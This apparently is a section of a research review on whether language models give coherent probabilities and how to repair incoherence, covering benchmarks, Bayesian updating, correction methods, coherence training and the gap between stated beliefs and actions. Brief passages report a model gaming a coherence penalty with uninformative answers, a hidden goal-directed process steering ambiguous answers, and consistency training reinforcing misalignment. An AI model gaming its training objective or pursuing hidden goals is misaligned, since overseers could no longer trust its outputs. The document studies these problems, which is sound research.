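### Seven models

The seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. In the table, an asterisk means that the 95% confidence interval for persistent incoherence excludes zero.

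| Model | Mean gap, percentage points | Mean gap, log-odds | Persistent incoherence | Noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.08* | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2.1 | 0.15 | 0.27* | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5 | 0.26 | 0.28* | 0.50 | 4,400 |
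| GLM 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.1 | 0.37 | 0.35* | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the probabilities implied by their own decompositions by less than 2 percentage points on average. Potash found persistent incoherence in GPT-6.1 Sol but not in Opus. This does not show that Opus is more coherent, because GPT-6.1 Sol's answers varied so little that even a small inconsistency was detectable, and the interval for Opus runs from 0 to 0.14.

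Potash describes the persistent incoherence of Haiku, Gemini and DeepSeek as substantial. Gemini and GLM have the same mean gap in log-odds and about the same noise, but only Gemini's incoherence clearly persists. Averaging several answers should therefore help GLM more than Gemini. Most of DeepSeek's incoherence came from a few items on which it was far off. Its median gap was only 0.3 percentage points, the same as GPT-6.1 Sol's.

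These errors have no common direction that a user could correct for. Direct answers tended to be higher than decompositions for Haiku and DeepSeek and lower for Gemini, but in all three models the differences between items were much larger than the overall tendency. The figures for persistent incoherence also come from only 83 comparisons per model, and their intervals are wide. Grok's interval runs from 0 to 0.32, so its incoherence may be as persistent as Gemini's.

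All seven models did well on news and pump items when the records gave every number, with mean gaps of at most 0.055 log-odds. Vague words alone caused few problems. On pump faults described only in words, six of the models had mean gaps between 0.04 and 0.11. The claims with several steps were much harder. When their evidence was in words, Gemini's mean gap rose to 0.64 and Haiku's to 0.80.

The probabilities a model gave to the possible cases, such as a careful and a careless source, nearly always summed to 1, even though they too came from separate calls. The median deviation was at most 0.02 for every model, whereas the probabilities for multiple-choice options totaled 198% to 315%. These models are newer than the ones tested on multiple-choice options and reason before answering, and no prompt proposed an answer for them to judge, so it is unclear which difference matters.

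One item about batteries shows how a gap can reveal that a model answered a different question. Technicians had charged some batteries slowly and others fast, and Potash asked how likely a battery picked from the whole batch would be to keep its capacity if somebody charged it slowly. They had used slow charging mostly on batteries from an older production line, which happened to do well with it. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is exactly the success rate among the batteries that had been charged slowly. The correct calculation weights each production line by its share of the whole batch:

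0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386 = 0.605.

DeepSeek had given every number in this calculation correctly when asked for the parts. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging. Otherwise, the models' direct answers to such causal questions almost exactly matched the results calculated from their parts.

### Which answer was nearer the truth?

Splitting the question gave an answer closer to the truth than the direct answer in 39% to 49% of 130 comparisons, depending on the model. It reduced the average error slightly for Gemini, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok, and increased it for the other four.

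The choice matters most when the two answers are far apart. The next table covers the cases where they differed by more than 0.5 log-odds. Errors are also in log-odds, and an error of 1.68 is like answering 84% when the truth is 50%.

| Model | Cases | Error of direct answer | Error of decomposition | Decomposition closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 1.68 | 1.25 | 64% |
| Grok 4.7 | 20 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 50% |
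| GLM 5.3 | 26 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 16 | 0.75 | 1.09 | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 0.89 | 1.41 | 28% |

Claude Opus 5.5 had only four such cases and GPT-6.1 Sol had two. When the decomposition and the direct answer disagree, the decomposition is the better one to trust for Gemini, and the direct answer is better for Haiku. DeepSeek's decompositions went wrong mainly because of inaccurate probabilities for the conditions, such as whether a source was careful, rather than inaccurate probabilities for what would follow under each condition.

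A large gap is still a useful warning for any of these models. The direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap exceeded 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1. Some of this follows from arithmetic, because two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth.

Longer reasoning did not predict coherence. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, and DeepSeek used more than thirty times as many as either. The models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within a model. The correlations between reasoning length and coherence ranged from −0.08 to +0.13, none distinguishable from zero. This test relied on variation in length that happened to occur, so it doesn't show how telling a model to think harder would affect its coherence.

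### Populations and their subgroups

The law of total probability also applies to groups of people, with each group weighted by its share of the population. Suppose a model estimates that 60% of a country's adults support a policy. When asked about age groups, it estimates 70% support among people under 50, who make up 55% of adults, and 40% among everyone else. The group estimates imply overall support of 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.40, or 56.5%, which is inconsistent with the model's estimate of 60%.

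Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, ran this test on frontier models in several subject areas. They divided a population in two, divided each half again, and so on, then compared the direct estimate for the whole population with totals from finer and finer groups. They found widespread inconsistencies. They looked most closely at *persona prompting*, in which a prompt describes the people whose answers the model should predict. Estimates built from finer groups often matched data from real people better than the direct estimate did. The researchers call this pattern the *macro fallacy* and found it with different ways of dividing the population and different quantities to estimate. They conclude that the models contain information about subgroups that they do not reliably use when asked about everyone.

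Differences between the tasks may explain why decomposition helped here but rarely did in Potash's tests. Potash's models received all the evidence in every call, so splitting the question added steps but no knowledge. By contrast, a prompt about retired farmers might lead a model to use facts that it would not use for a question about the whole country. The improvement could also come from averaging many estimates, since their errors partly cancel.

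Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026), in *Same Place, Different Answer*, asked models for the population of each census tract and block group in Cook County, Illinois, one area per call. The US census divides a county into tracts and each tract into block groups, so a tract's population is exactly the sum of its block groups' populations. Dividing an area's population by the county's gives the probability that a randomly chosen county resident lives there, so these probabilities must add up in the same way.

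Shah and colleagues first tested nine combinations of a model and a reasoning setting on 30 tracts. The median gap between a tract's estimate and the sum of its parts was between 12.0% and 21.4%, even though each estimate was averaged over two or three runs. Noise alone would have produced a gap of 3.4% to 7.7%. The team also varied how much GPT-6.1 Sol reasoned, which Potash had not done. More reasoning reduced the disagreement between repeated estimates for the same tract from 12.0% at low effort to 8.5% at high effort, but it did not make the estimates more coherent. The median gap was 12.0% at low effort, 12.6% at medium and 13.4% at high.

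In a second study of 300 tracts and three models, the error depended on how many block groups a tract contained. The estimates for the parts added up to 2% to 12% less than the direct estimate for the whole when a tract had two block groups, and 24% to 44% more when it had six or seven. The models' estimates were pulled towards a typical size for each type of area, so estimates for small block groups were too high, and the excess grew with each block group added to the sum. The Bayesian sampler's pull towards 0.5 makes the probabilities of parts add up to the wrong total for the same reason.

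Some of this gap may come from missing information rather than incoherence. The researchers knew how many block groups each tract had when they added the answers, but they did not include that number in the questions about single areas. A forecaster who doesn't know whether there are two or seven cannot make the parts add up. In the first study, stating the number reduced the gap from 12.0% to 9.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 17.2% to 12.0% for GPT-6 Luna, but raised it from 15.3% to 19.8% for GPT-5.4. Missing information therefore explains only part of the gap.

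The sum of the parts was nevertheless the better estimate of a tract's population. Across about 145 tracts, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct estimate was typically off by a factor of 1.20, and averaging twelve direct estimates hardly changed this. The sum of its estimates for the block groups was off by a factor of only 1.14. So the improvement did not come just from using more answers, which supports Wolf and colleagues' view that asking about the parts draws on additional knowledge. Multiplying the number of block groups by the model's estimate of their average size in the county was less accurate than either the direct estimate or the sum, with a typical factor of 1.25.

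### Prior beliefs and new evidence

Bayes' rule combines a prior with the *likelihood*, which is how well each hypothesis predicts the evidence, to give an updated belief called the *posterior*. For two hypotheses c₁ and c₂ and evidence x,

P(c₁ given x) / P(c₂ given x) = [P(c₁) / P(c₂)] × [P(x given c₁) / P(x given c₂)].

In logarithms, the change in belief should equal the log of the likelihood ratio:

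log posterior ratio − log prior ratio = log likelihood ratio.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) uses token probabilities to compare the two sides of the theorem. In one example, the text mentions a conversation about literature and continues "My favourite author is". The probabilities of "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as the next words give the prior ratio. Inserting "I prefer reading social observers" before "My favourite author is" and measuring the same probabilities again gives the posterior ratio. The likelihood for each author is the probability of "social observers" after "I prefer reading" when the text has already named that author as the favourite.

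Suppose a model initially assigns Austen half the probability of Shakespeare, and "social observers" is three times as likely after Austen's name as after Shakespeare's. The posterior ratio of Austen to Shakespeare should be 0.5 × 3, or 1.5. If the model's ratio is only 0.9, the log ratio has risen by log(0.9 / 0.5), or 0.59, instead of log 3, or 1.10. The change is in the right direction but only about half as large as the model's own likelihoods imply.

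The *Bayesian coherence coefficient* is the correlation between the expected and observed changes. Imran and colleagues computed it from 6,460 such comparisons in ten categories. They tested only base models. The table lists a small and a large model from each of the five families.

| Family | Parameters, billions | Coherence coefficient | Slope of observed on expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.6 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 |
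| Pythia | 0.21 and 12 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 and 10 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 and 8 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 and 15 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 |

Across all the models tested, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. It also rose with scores on four of six standard benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro.

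A model that always updated exactly half as much as it should would have a perfect coefficient of 1 without following Bayes' rule. The slope better reflects the size of the updates, and it should also be 1. At the best slope in the table, 0.48, evidence that favours one of two equally likely hypotheses by four to one would raise that hypothesis's probability to about 66% instead of 80%. The shortfall was larger when the evidence was a phrase the model considered unlikely. Imran and colleagues leave the cause of the under-updating to further research.

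A model can also fail this test even if its distribution over strings is perfectly coherent. The prior multiplied by the likelihood is the probability of a text that names the author and then gives the preference, while the posterior comes from a text with the same statements in the opposite order. The model may assign relatively more probability to one order for Austen and to the other for Shakespeare. This breaks Bayes' rule only if both orders express the same claims and nothing else. That assumption is reasonable for these sentences, but some of the deviation may be due to writing habits.

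The rise with model size contrasts with the early forecasting test, in which GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5-turbo on Bayes' rule. Imran and colleagues suggest that the earlier score, which measured the size of the error, penalized models that made more confident predictions. The two studies also used different readouts and kinds of model, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

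Larger models also have trouble over a long series of updates. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play games with hidden information, such as an opponent's strategy. They trained simple probes to read estimates of the hidden facts from the models' activations. As the games went on, changes in these estimates drifted away from Bayes' rule, and the models reacted too little to new moves. The first and most recent moves also had too much influence on the estimates. Sobotka and colleagues caution that the decoded estimates are not necessarily beliefs in the philosophical sense.

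Newer models do much better when they can reason and the task supplies the starting probabilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tests this with ProteinWorld, in which a model has to identify an invented type of protein from a series of experiments. Each test has new proteins, properties and probabilities, so the model can't rely on memory. The paper compares the model's stated probabilities with the exact posterior. Models that did not reason violated Bayes' rule. Recent reasoning models computed the posterior exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also run code, they came close to the posterior even in versions with no exact formula.

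These results agree with Potash's, where nearly every model was coherent when a news or pump item included all the numbers. Current reasoning models can evidently apply Bayes' rule to probabilities they are given. In ProteinWorld, models don't have to supply their own likelihoods, so a model could score perfectly and still revise its forecast of an election by more or less than its separately stated likelihoods imply.

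## Ways to make the answers coherent

A researcher whose model assigns a probability of 0.6 to both a claim and its negation can correct the probabilities, change how the question is asked, or retrain the model. Correcting the probabilities takes the least work and comes with a mathematical guarantee, though the guarantee is more limited than it first seems.

### The nearest coherent probabilities

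*Projecting* a set of probabilities means replacing it with the nearest coherent set, usually the one that minimizes the sum of the squared changes. For a claim and its negation, this splits the excess over 1 equally, so 0.6 and 0.6 become 0.5 and 0.5.

This correction lowers the total squared error whether or not the claim is true. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so the original answers have squared errors of 0.4² and 0.6², which sum to 0.52. After the correction, the squared errors are 0.5² and 0.5², which sum to 0.50.

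Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that such an improvement always exists. One forecast *dominates* another if it scores better in every possible outcome. For every incoherent forecast there is a coherent one that dominates it, and nothing dominates a coherent forecast. The theorem holds for any continuous *proper* scoring rule. A rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Squared error is proper, and under it someone who gives an event a probability of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65. Absolute error is improper because the same person expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6 and only 0.47 for reporting 0.65. The proof assumes that the total score is a sum of separate scores for each event, and *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions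 for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) discusses later results that need much weaker conditions.

For squared error, the proof uses the same geometry as de Finetti's theorem. Let *f* be a forecast outside the flat-sided shape of coherent forecasts, *g* the nearest point inside it, and *w* any outcome. The angle at *g* between the lines to *f* and to *w* must be at least 90 degrees, because otherwise a small step from *g* towards *w* would bring it closer to *f*. By Pythagoras's theorem,

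distance(*f*, *w*)² ≥ distance(*f*, *g*)² + distance(*g*, *w*)².

The squared distance from a forecast to the outcome is its total squared error, so projection reduces the error by at least the squared distance the forecast moves. Moving 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.5 reduces the error by 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02. Dragonevskiy points out that the argument still holds when only some of the rules of probability are enforced, because the larger shape formed by the allowed forecasts still contains every outcome.

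The guarantee applies to the total squared error, not to the error of each answer. If the claim turns out to be true, its squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.25, while the negation's falls from 0.36 to 0.25. A user who cared only about the claim would have done better with the original 0.6. This may be one reason projecting GPT-5.1's forecasts improved Yuan and colleagues' Brier score on the original questions by only 2.8%. The theorem also doesn't imply that every coherent forecast is more accurate than every incoherent one. Probabilities of 0.9 for the claim and 0.2 for its negation are incoherent, but if the claim is true their total squared error is 0.05, compared with 0.5 for the coherent pair 0.5 and 0.5.

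### Merging estimates that conflict

*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) gives a general method for merging inconsistent estimates from one or several forecasters. The researcher chooses a function, such as squared distance, that measures how far a candidate probability *p* is from an estimate *q*, adds it up over all the estimates, and finds the set of coherent probabilities with the lowest total. Under mild conditions, this set is unique.

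Besides squared distance, they consider the *binary KL divergence*,

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)),

which corresponds to scoring forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Suppose a model gives 0.80, 0.30 and 0.10 to three outcomes of which exactly one will occur. The total is 1.20, and the corrected values depend on the method.

| Method | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
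|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Smallest squared changes | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Smallest binary KL divergence | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Dividing by the total | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Minimizing squared distance subtracts the same amount from each outcome's probability, so outcome C loses two thirds of its probability. Minimizing the KL divergence lowers all three log-odds by the same amount, about 0.45 here, and reduces small probabilities less than squared distance does.

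The difference can be large when two estimates concern the same event. If one estimate is 0.50 and the other 0.98, minimizing the KL divergence averages their log-odds and gives 0.875. Swapping *p* and *q* in the formula gives the ordinary average, 0.74. Hess and Levine show that the swapped version is the maximum-likelihood answer when each estimate is the share of successes in a known number of independent trials, with more weight for estimates based on more trials, so it is a natural choice for sampled frequencies. The KL version gives more weight to extreme estimates, which is risky with language models because many of them produce estimates of 0.95 or more on questions they get wrong.

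### Asking about the alternatives

Merging requires several estimates, so how the model is asked for them also matters. In Andrews and Sarkar's stock experiment, asking GPT-OSS-120B about all the related events together almost removed its incoherence. Averaging repeated answers removes noise. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) had models invent rival answers, then used the models' confidence in the rivals to correct their confidence in the original answer.

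Wang and Stengel-Eskin start from the idea that models are suggestible. A model that knows little about a claim may become more confident in it just because the claim appears in the prompt. If it does not know who Kang Ji-hwan is, it might give a 60% probability that he was born in 1980 and also 60% that he was born in 1990. They assume that suggestibility multiplies the confidence in all competing answers to a question by roughly the same factor, so dividing each confidence by the total should remove the effect. Their method, DINCO, works as follows.

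1. The model answers the question.
2. It generates *distractors*, which are alternative answers it finds plausible. A search over the token probabilities finds likely candidates, or, if those are unavailable, the model writes a list.
3. The model gives its confidence in each answer separately, either as a stated probability or as P(True).
4. A second model compares the meanings. Distractors that repeat one another count for less, and so do distractors that could be true together with the original answer.
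5. The researcher divides the confidence in the original answer by the weighted total, or leaves it alone if the total is below 1.
6. The researcher averages the result with the answer's sampled frequency.

Suppose the model gives 0.6 to 1980, 0.6 to 1990 and 0.3 to 1985. These add up to 1.5, and dividing by that total lowers the confidence in 1980 to 0.40. If five of ten sampled replies give 1980, the final value is the average of 0.40 and that 0.50 share, or 0.45.

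Wang and Stengel-Eskin first checked their assumption on 1,000 trivia questions with Qwen3-8B. The total confidence over ten candidate answers tended to be higher when the model's answer was wrong, so an excessive total is some evidence of an error. Compared with the best competing method, DINCO reduced expected calibration error by an average of 0.077 on those trivia questions, 0.092 on a harder set of factual questions and 0.055 on claims in biographies. DINCO with ten calls to the model also beat the sampled frequency from a hundred calls, so extra computation cannot explain the gain.

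This is the best evidence that correcting for incoherence can make a model's confidence more useful. Each question has its own total, so the method can also change how answers to different questions rank by confidence, which a single recalibration curve cannot do. But half of the final score is a sampled frequency, so not all of the gain comes from normalization. The method also depends on the model generating plausible rival answers. If it misses them, the total is too small and the confidence stays too high.

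### Betting against the forecaster

Paleka and colleagues turned their betting measure into a repair called ArbitrageForecaster, which wraps around an ordinary forecaster. To answer a question, it

1. writes one or more logically related questions, such as the negation,
2. asks the ordinary forecaster for a probability for each question separately, and
3. works out the prices to which a trader would move these probabilities to guarantee the largest profit, and returns the new price of the original question.

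For the ferry, with 0.70 for "runs" and 0.40 for "does not run", the result is about 0.65. Merging with the KL divergence gives the same result, because both methods average the log-odds of 0.70 and 0.60 (1 − 0.40).

Forecasts corrected by ArbitrageForecaster can still be incoherent. Suppose the ordinary forecaster gives a question 0.5, a paraphrase 0.6, and a paraphrase of that paraphrase 0.7. After one round of correction, the question gets about 0.55, but the first paraphrase gets about 0.65 because it is corrected using the second. Paleka and colleagues therefore applied the procedure to its own output, up to four times. Each extra round on a pair of questions doubles the number of forecasts, to as many as sixteen, and the cost limited the experiments to GPT-4o-mini and three rules.

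ArbitrageForecaster became more coherent on the rule it corrected for, and each extra round of correction increased the gain. The improvement was largest for negations, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for the law of total probability. Correcting for negations and paraphrases together improved coherence on both. However, correcting for one rule did not reliably improve coherence on the others, and accuracy did not reliably improve either.

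The lack of a gain in accuracy is consistent with the dominance theorem. The trader's guaranteed profit equals the guaranteed improvement in the total logarithmic score over the related questions. That profit is only about 0.01 for the ferry pair, and ArbitrageForecaster returns only one of the two corrected answers. The repair also leaves the underlying model unchanged, so there is little reason to expect coherence on questions that nobody compared.

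### Training against incoherence

Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary training on text will not produce coherence across different ways of asking, however large the model. For example, a corpus might have two authors who disagree about a claim. The one who accepts it writes 80% of the formal texts, and the one who rejects it writes 80% of the casual ones. A model that imitates this corpus perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.8 in a formal context and 0.2 in a casual one. Someone who buys a bet on the claim from the model at 0.2 and sells it back at 0.8 gains 0.6 whether or not the claim is true.

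The imitator is arguably behaving rationally, since style in this corpus is evidence about the author. Dragonevskiy accepts this but argues that a user's choice of style is not evidence about the claim. The training objective never compares the model's answers in two contexts, so it does not train them to agree.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose adding the comparison. They define a function that scores the answers to several related inputs together, for example 0 if two answers are consistent and −1 if they are not. Developers could use it as a penalty, so that

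training loss = ordinary loss + λ × inconsistency,

where λ sets how much consistency matters. They could instead allow only models that satisfy the constraint exactly, or find the nearest consistent set of answers and train the model towards it, which resembles projection. Pres and colleagues present this as a common framework for many existing methods, and their paper is an argument, not an experiment. They acknowledge that consistency could make a model worse at tasks where its answer ought to depend on context, and regard the size of this cost as an open question.

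Their framework leaves open which relations to enforce. Andrews proposes taking them from *representation theorems*, which show that behaviour satisfies certain axioms exactly when some well-defined objective could explain it. One is de Finetti's theorem, whose penalty is the arbitrage profit. A second, due to Afriat, concerns purchases at varying prices. Its penalty reflects how much a model's budgets would have to shrink, when its purchases are compared, before its choices stopped contradicting one another. A third, by Echenique and Saito, concerns purchases of assets that pay out in different circumstances, and tests whether a single probability distribution and a single utility function could explain them all. All three penalties require only the model's answers to invented problems, with no human labels. Andrews suggests wording each problem in several ways, so that inconsistency between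 wordings also counts, and using a second model to search for problems that expose violations.

Andrews proposes these penalties but has not trained a model with them. The evidence he cites comes from other methods. Betz and Richardson (2023) made models more coherent by training them on their own outputs, using synthetic data. Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with a self-consistency loss to reduce one kind of inconsistency in their predictions.

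Dragonevskiy tested the betting penalty on small models. Before training, a bettor could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked by exploiting negations and differences between question formats. Training against the most profitable bets cut the profit on negations about a hundredfold. It also improved coherence on a more complex pattern not used in training. This generalization went beyond what Dragonevskiy's theory had predicted, whereas ArbitrageForecaster failed to generalize. But in half of the runs, the model avoided the penalty by giving uninformative answers.

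A second experiment added a calibration term and met all the success criteria Dragonevskiy had registered in advance, with no loss of accuracy on the task. Training with the calibration term alone reduced incoherence on negations by a factor of about 2.4, but the improvement across question formats came from the betting penalty. The training also worked on a second family of models and carried over to a new wording of negation, though it worked less well there than on the trained wording. It did not reduce models' tendency to invent facts.

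### Scientist AI

LawZero's Scientist AI proposal goes furthest, because it would make coherent probabilities the purpose of training from the start. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a Predictor that approximates the Bayesian posterior given a fixed prior and the training data. If *P* is the posterior and *Q* the Predictor, they require a training objective *J* such that

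*J*(*P*) = 0, and *J*(*Q*) > 0 for every *Q* other than *P*.

This demands more than coherence. A great many coherent distributions exist, and all but one of them would have a positive *J*.

The Predictor can answer a question directly or with help from a second component, the Explainer, which proposes statements that might account for the evidence, such as "this news source is careful". The Predictor estimates how likely those statements are and how likely the answer is if they hold, and the system averages over them, as the law of total probability requires. Bengio and colleagues expect direct answers to be "potentially incoherent" and introduce the averaging partly to improve them. The objective also penalizes inconsistent probabilities within an explanation, so a chain of plausible steps that doesn't support its conclusion would increase the Predictor's training loss.

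Requiring a single correct answer is a safety measure. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on Scientist AI, if several answers were equally correct, a hidden goal-directed process could choose the one that pushed events toward its goal. Contradictory questions allow this because any answer to them would satisfy the objective. For example, the probability that the ferry runs, given that there both is and is not a storm, is zero divided by zero. The system must therefore exclude such questions.

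Bengio and colleagues state what *J* must achieve but report no experiments with a trained Predictor. Exact posteriors are usually too hard to compute, so a real Predictor's direct and averaged answers would agree only approximately. Potash's results come from models without this training, so they cannot show whether it would work.

### Coherent answers that are worthless

The collapse in Dragonevskiy's experiment illustrates the main difficulty with all training for coherence, which is that a model can become more coherent without becoming more accurate. It can pass several of the checks by always answering 0.5. It can also pick one complete story about the future, such as one with a storm, no ferry and a recession in March, and assign probability 1 to everything in the story and 0 to everything else. No bettor can guarantee a profit against these probabilities, because the story could come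 true. The extreme confidence of Dragonevskiy's largest model is a partial example of this second strategy.

Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on a consistency score may learn to raise the score without forecasting any better. They suggest drawing at random from many checks, or having an adversary write new ones. More checks would catch a model that always answers 0.5, but not one whose answers all fit a single complete but false story, because those answers pass every possible test of coherence.

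The rules of probability alone cannot rule out that model. The most direct remedy is to score some answers against known outcomes, as a calibration or accuracy term does. Dragonevskiy uses the dominance theorem to argue that such a term need not conflict with a coherence penalty, because the most accurate forecasts are coherent anyway. But the developer then needs known outcomes, and the main attraction of coherence tests was that they didn't require them. Pres and colleagues also suggest keeping the trained model close to the original one. That requires no outcomes, but it preserves the original's mistakes along with its knowledge, and consistency training can even make those mistakes worse. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) cites a finding by Africa and Mani that this kind of training can reinforce misalignment a model already has.

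A different remedy comes from research that reads beliefs from a model's activations. Hess and Levine discuss a loss that Burns and colleagues used to train such a reader,

(*a* + *b* − 1)² + min(*a*, *b*)²,

where *a* and *b* are the probabilities of a claim and its negation. The second term rewards decisive answers. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 are coherent but cost 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 cost only 0.01. This prevents constant answers by encouraging extreme ones, since the cost reaches zero only at certainty. It may suit facts that a model knows, but it would penalize a well-founded 0.7 for rain.

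Bengio and colleagues address extreme answers with a condition they call *epistemic caution*. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, the Predictor fails if it assigns a claim a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.90, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.10. They prove that these failures become rare with enough training, but the proof assumes the Predictor converges to the posterior, which is hard to achieve.

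Tests can also guard against answers that are coherent but inaccurate. Potash kept only items whose correct probabilities lay between 0.1 and 0.9 and whose answers depended noticeably on the unstated fact. On such items, constant or extreme answers produce large errors even if they are perfectly coherent. Invented problems like these could supply the missing accuracy term in training without waiting for real events. Andrews cites encouraging evidence from Qiu and colleagues (2026), who trained language models to imitate a Bayesian model's predictions and found that the improvement carried over to new tasks.

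## Whether models act on the probabilities they state

The repairs described above can make a model's stated probabilities agree with one another. But a haulier who lets a model book ferries and buy insurance also needs its decisions to agree with those probabilities. A model could say in one session that the probability of a storm is 0.10 and act in another as if it were 0.20.

A model's choices can provide another way to measure its probabilities. An agent that maximizes expected value switches from one action to another at a probability set by the payoffs, so its choice shows whether its probability is above or below that threshold.

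### From a choice to a probability

Suppose a storm could destroy cargo worth £1,000, and full insurance costs £150. If *p* is the probability of losing the cargo, going without insurance costs £1,000 × *p* on average. A haulier who wants the lowest average cost should buy insurance when *p* is above 0.15. For a choice between acting and not acting, the general formula is

threshold = cost of acting needlessly / (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act).

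Insuring cargo that arrives safely wastes the £150 premium. Losing uninsured cargo costs £1,000, which is £850 more than the premium. The threshold for buying insurance is therefore a loss probability of 150 / (150 + 850), or 0.15.

If a model gives the loss a probability of 0.10 but recommends the insurance, its advice is inconsistent with that probability under this rule. Researchers can vary the premium to find the probability implied by the model's advice, which they call a *revealed* belief. If the model recommends insurance at every premium up to £200 and advises against it from £250, it is acting as if *p* were between 0.20 and 0.25.

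A coherent model could still show this mismatch, because choices depend on preferences as well as probabilities. For example, a small firm might sensibly pay £200 to avoid an average loss of £100, because losing £1,000 could ruin it. Nobody knows what preferences, if any, a language model has when it makes a decision.

### What an action adds to the stated number

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a test that does not require knowing the model's preferences. If the stated probability is the belief the model acts on, its action should give a researcher who already knows that probability no further information about the truth.

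In an invented example, a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.30 probability of having a disease. In separate sessions, it decides whether to diagnose the disease.

| Model's decision | Patients | Patients who have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose the disease | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| Do not diagnose it | 60 | 10 (17%) |

The stated probability of 0.30 is perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the 100 patients are ill. But the patients the model diagnosed are three times as likely to be ill as the others, so its decisions must depend on information that this probability doesn't reflect. If an agent really gave every patient a probability of 0.30, it could only choose 40 of them at random to diagnose, and about 30% of each group would be ill.

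The test allows for imperfect rationality. Yamin and colleagues assume an agent that chooses each action *a* with probability *q*ₐ, where the probabilities maximize

Σₐ *q*ₐ × (expected utility of *a*) − C(*q*).

The function C is convex and penalizes some mixtures of actions more than others. Depending on its form, it can represent random mistakes, a pull towards a default policy or extra caution when the risks are unclear. The independence result requires only that the evidence affect the choice through the belief alone, so it holds even with the loss aversion and distorted probabilities of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk.

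This rules out preferences that vary with the evidence. For example, a doctor might underestimate how much age raises the risk of a disease but also prefer to err towards diagnosis in older patients. The doctor's stated probabilities could be sincere, but the diagnoses would contain information about who is ill that those probabilities lack. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that no observer could distinguish such a preference from a belief, and they count it as part of the belief. Without this restriction, some set of preferences could explain any behaviour.

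The study tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. Two tasks, on structural heart disease and diabetes, used real data. The other two, on fever and crying in children, used probability models that a paediatric expert had built. Each task had 200 cases, repeated five times. The model stated a probability in one session. In another, it said whether it could make a diagnosis and which one it would choose if it had to. These two answers determined its action, which was a positive diagnosis, a negative diagnosis or a deferral.

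Independence failed in all 16 combinations of model and task. To measure how large the failures were, the researchers trained one program to predict the true diagnosis from the stated probability alone and another to predict it from both the probability and the action.

| Model | Average reduction in squared prediction error from adding the action | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |
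| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |

Adding the action clearly improved the predictions in only eight of the 16 combinations, including all four on heart disease. So although the failures occurred in every combination, they were often small.

Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not remove them. This is unsurprising, because patients with the same stated probability also get the same recalibrated one, so recalibration cannot recover differences between patients that the stated probability left out.

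Noise in the stated numbers could explain part of the result. Repeated answers to the same question had a standard deviation of about 0.10 on average. Suppose a model tends to give one patient a probability of about 0.30 and another about 0.50, but once states 0.40 for both. In a separate session, it may diagnose only the patient with the higher risk. The action then adds information beyond the stated number, even though the model's numbers and actions agree on average. The test shows that a single stated number does not fully summarize what drives the action, but it does not distinguish noise from a persistent mismatch between numbers and actions.

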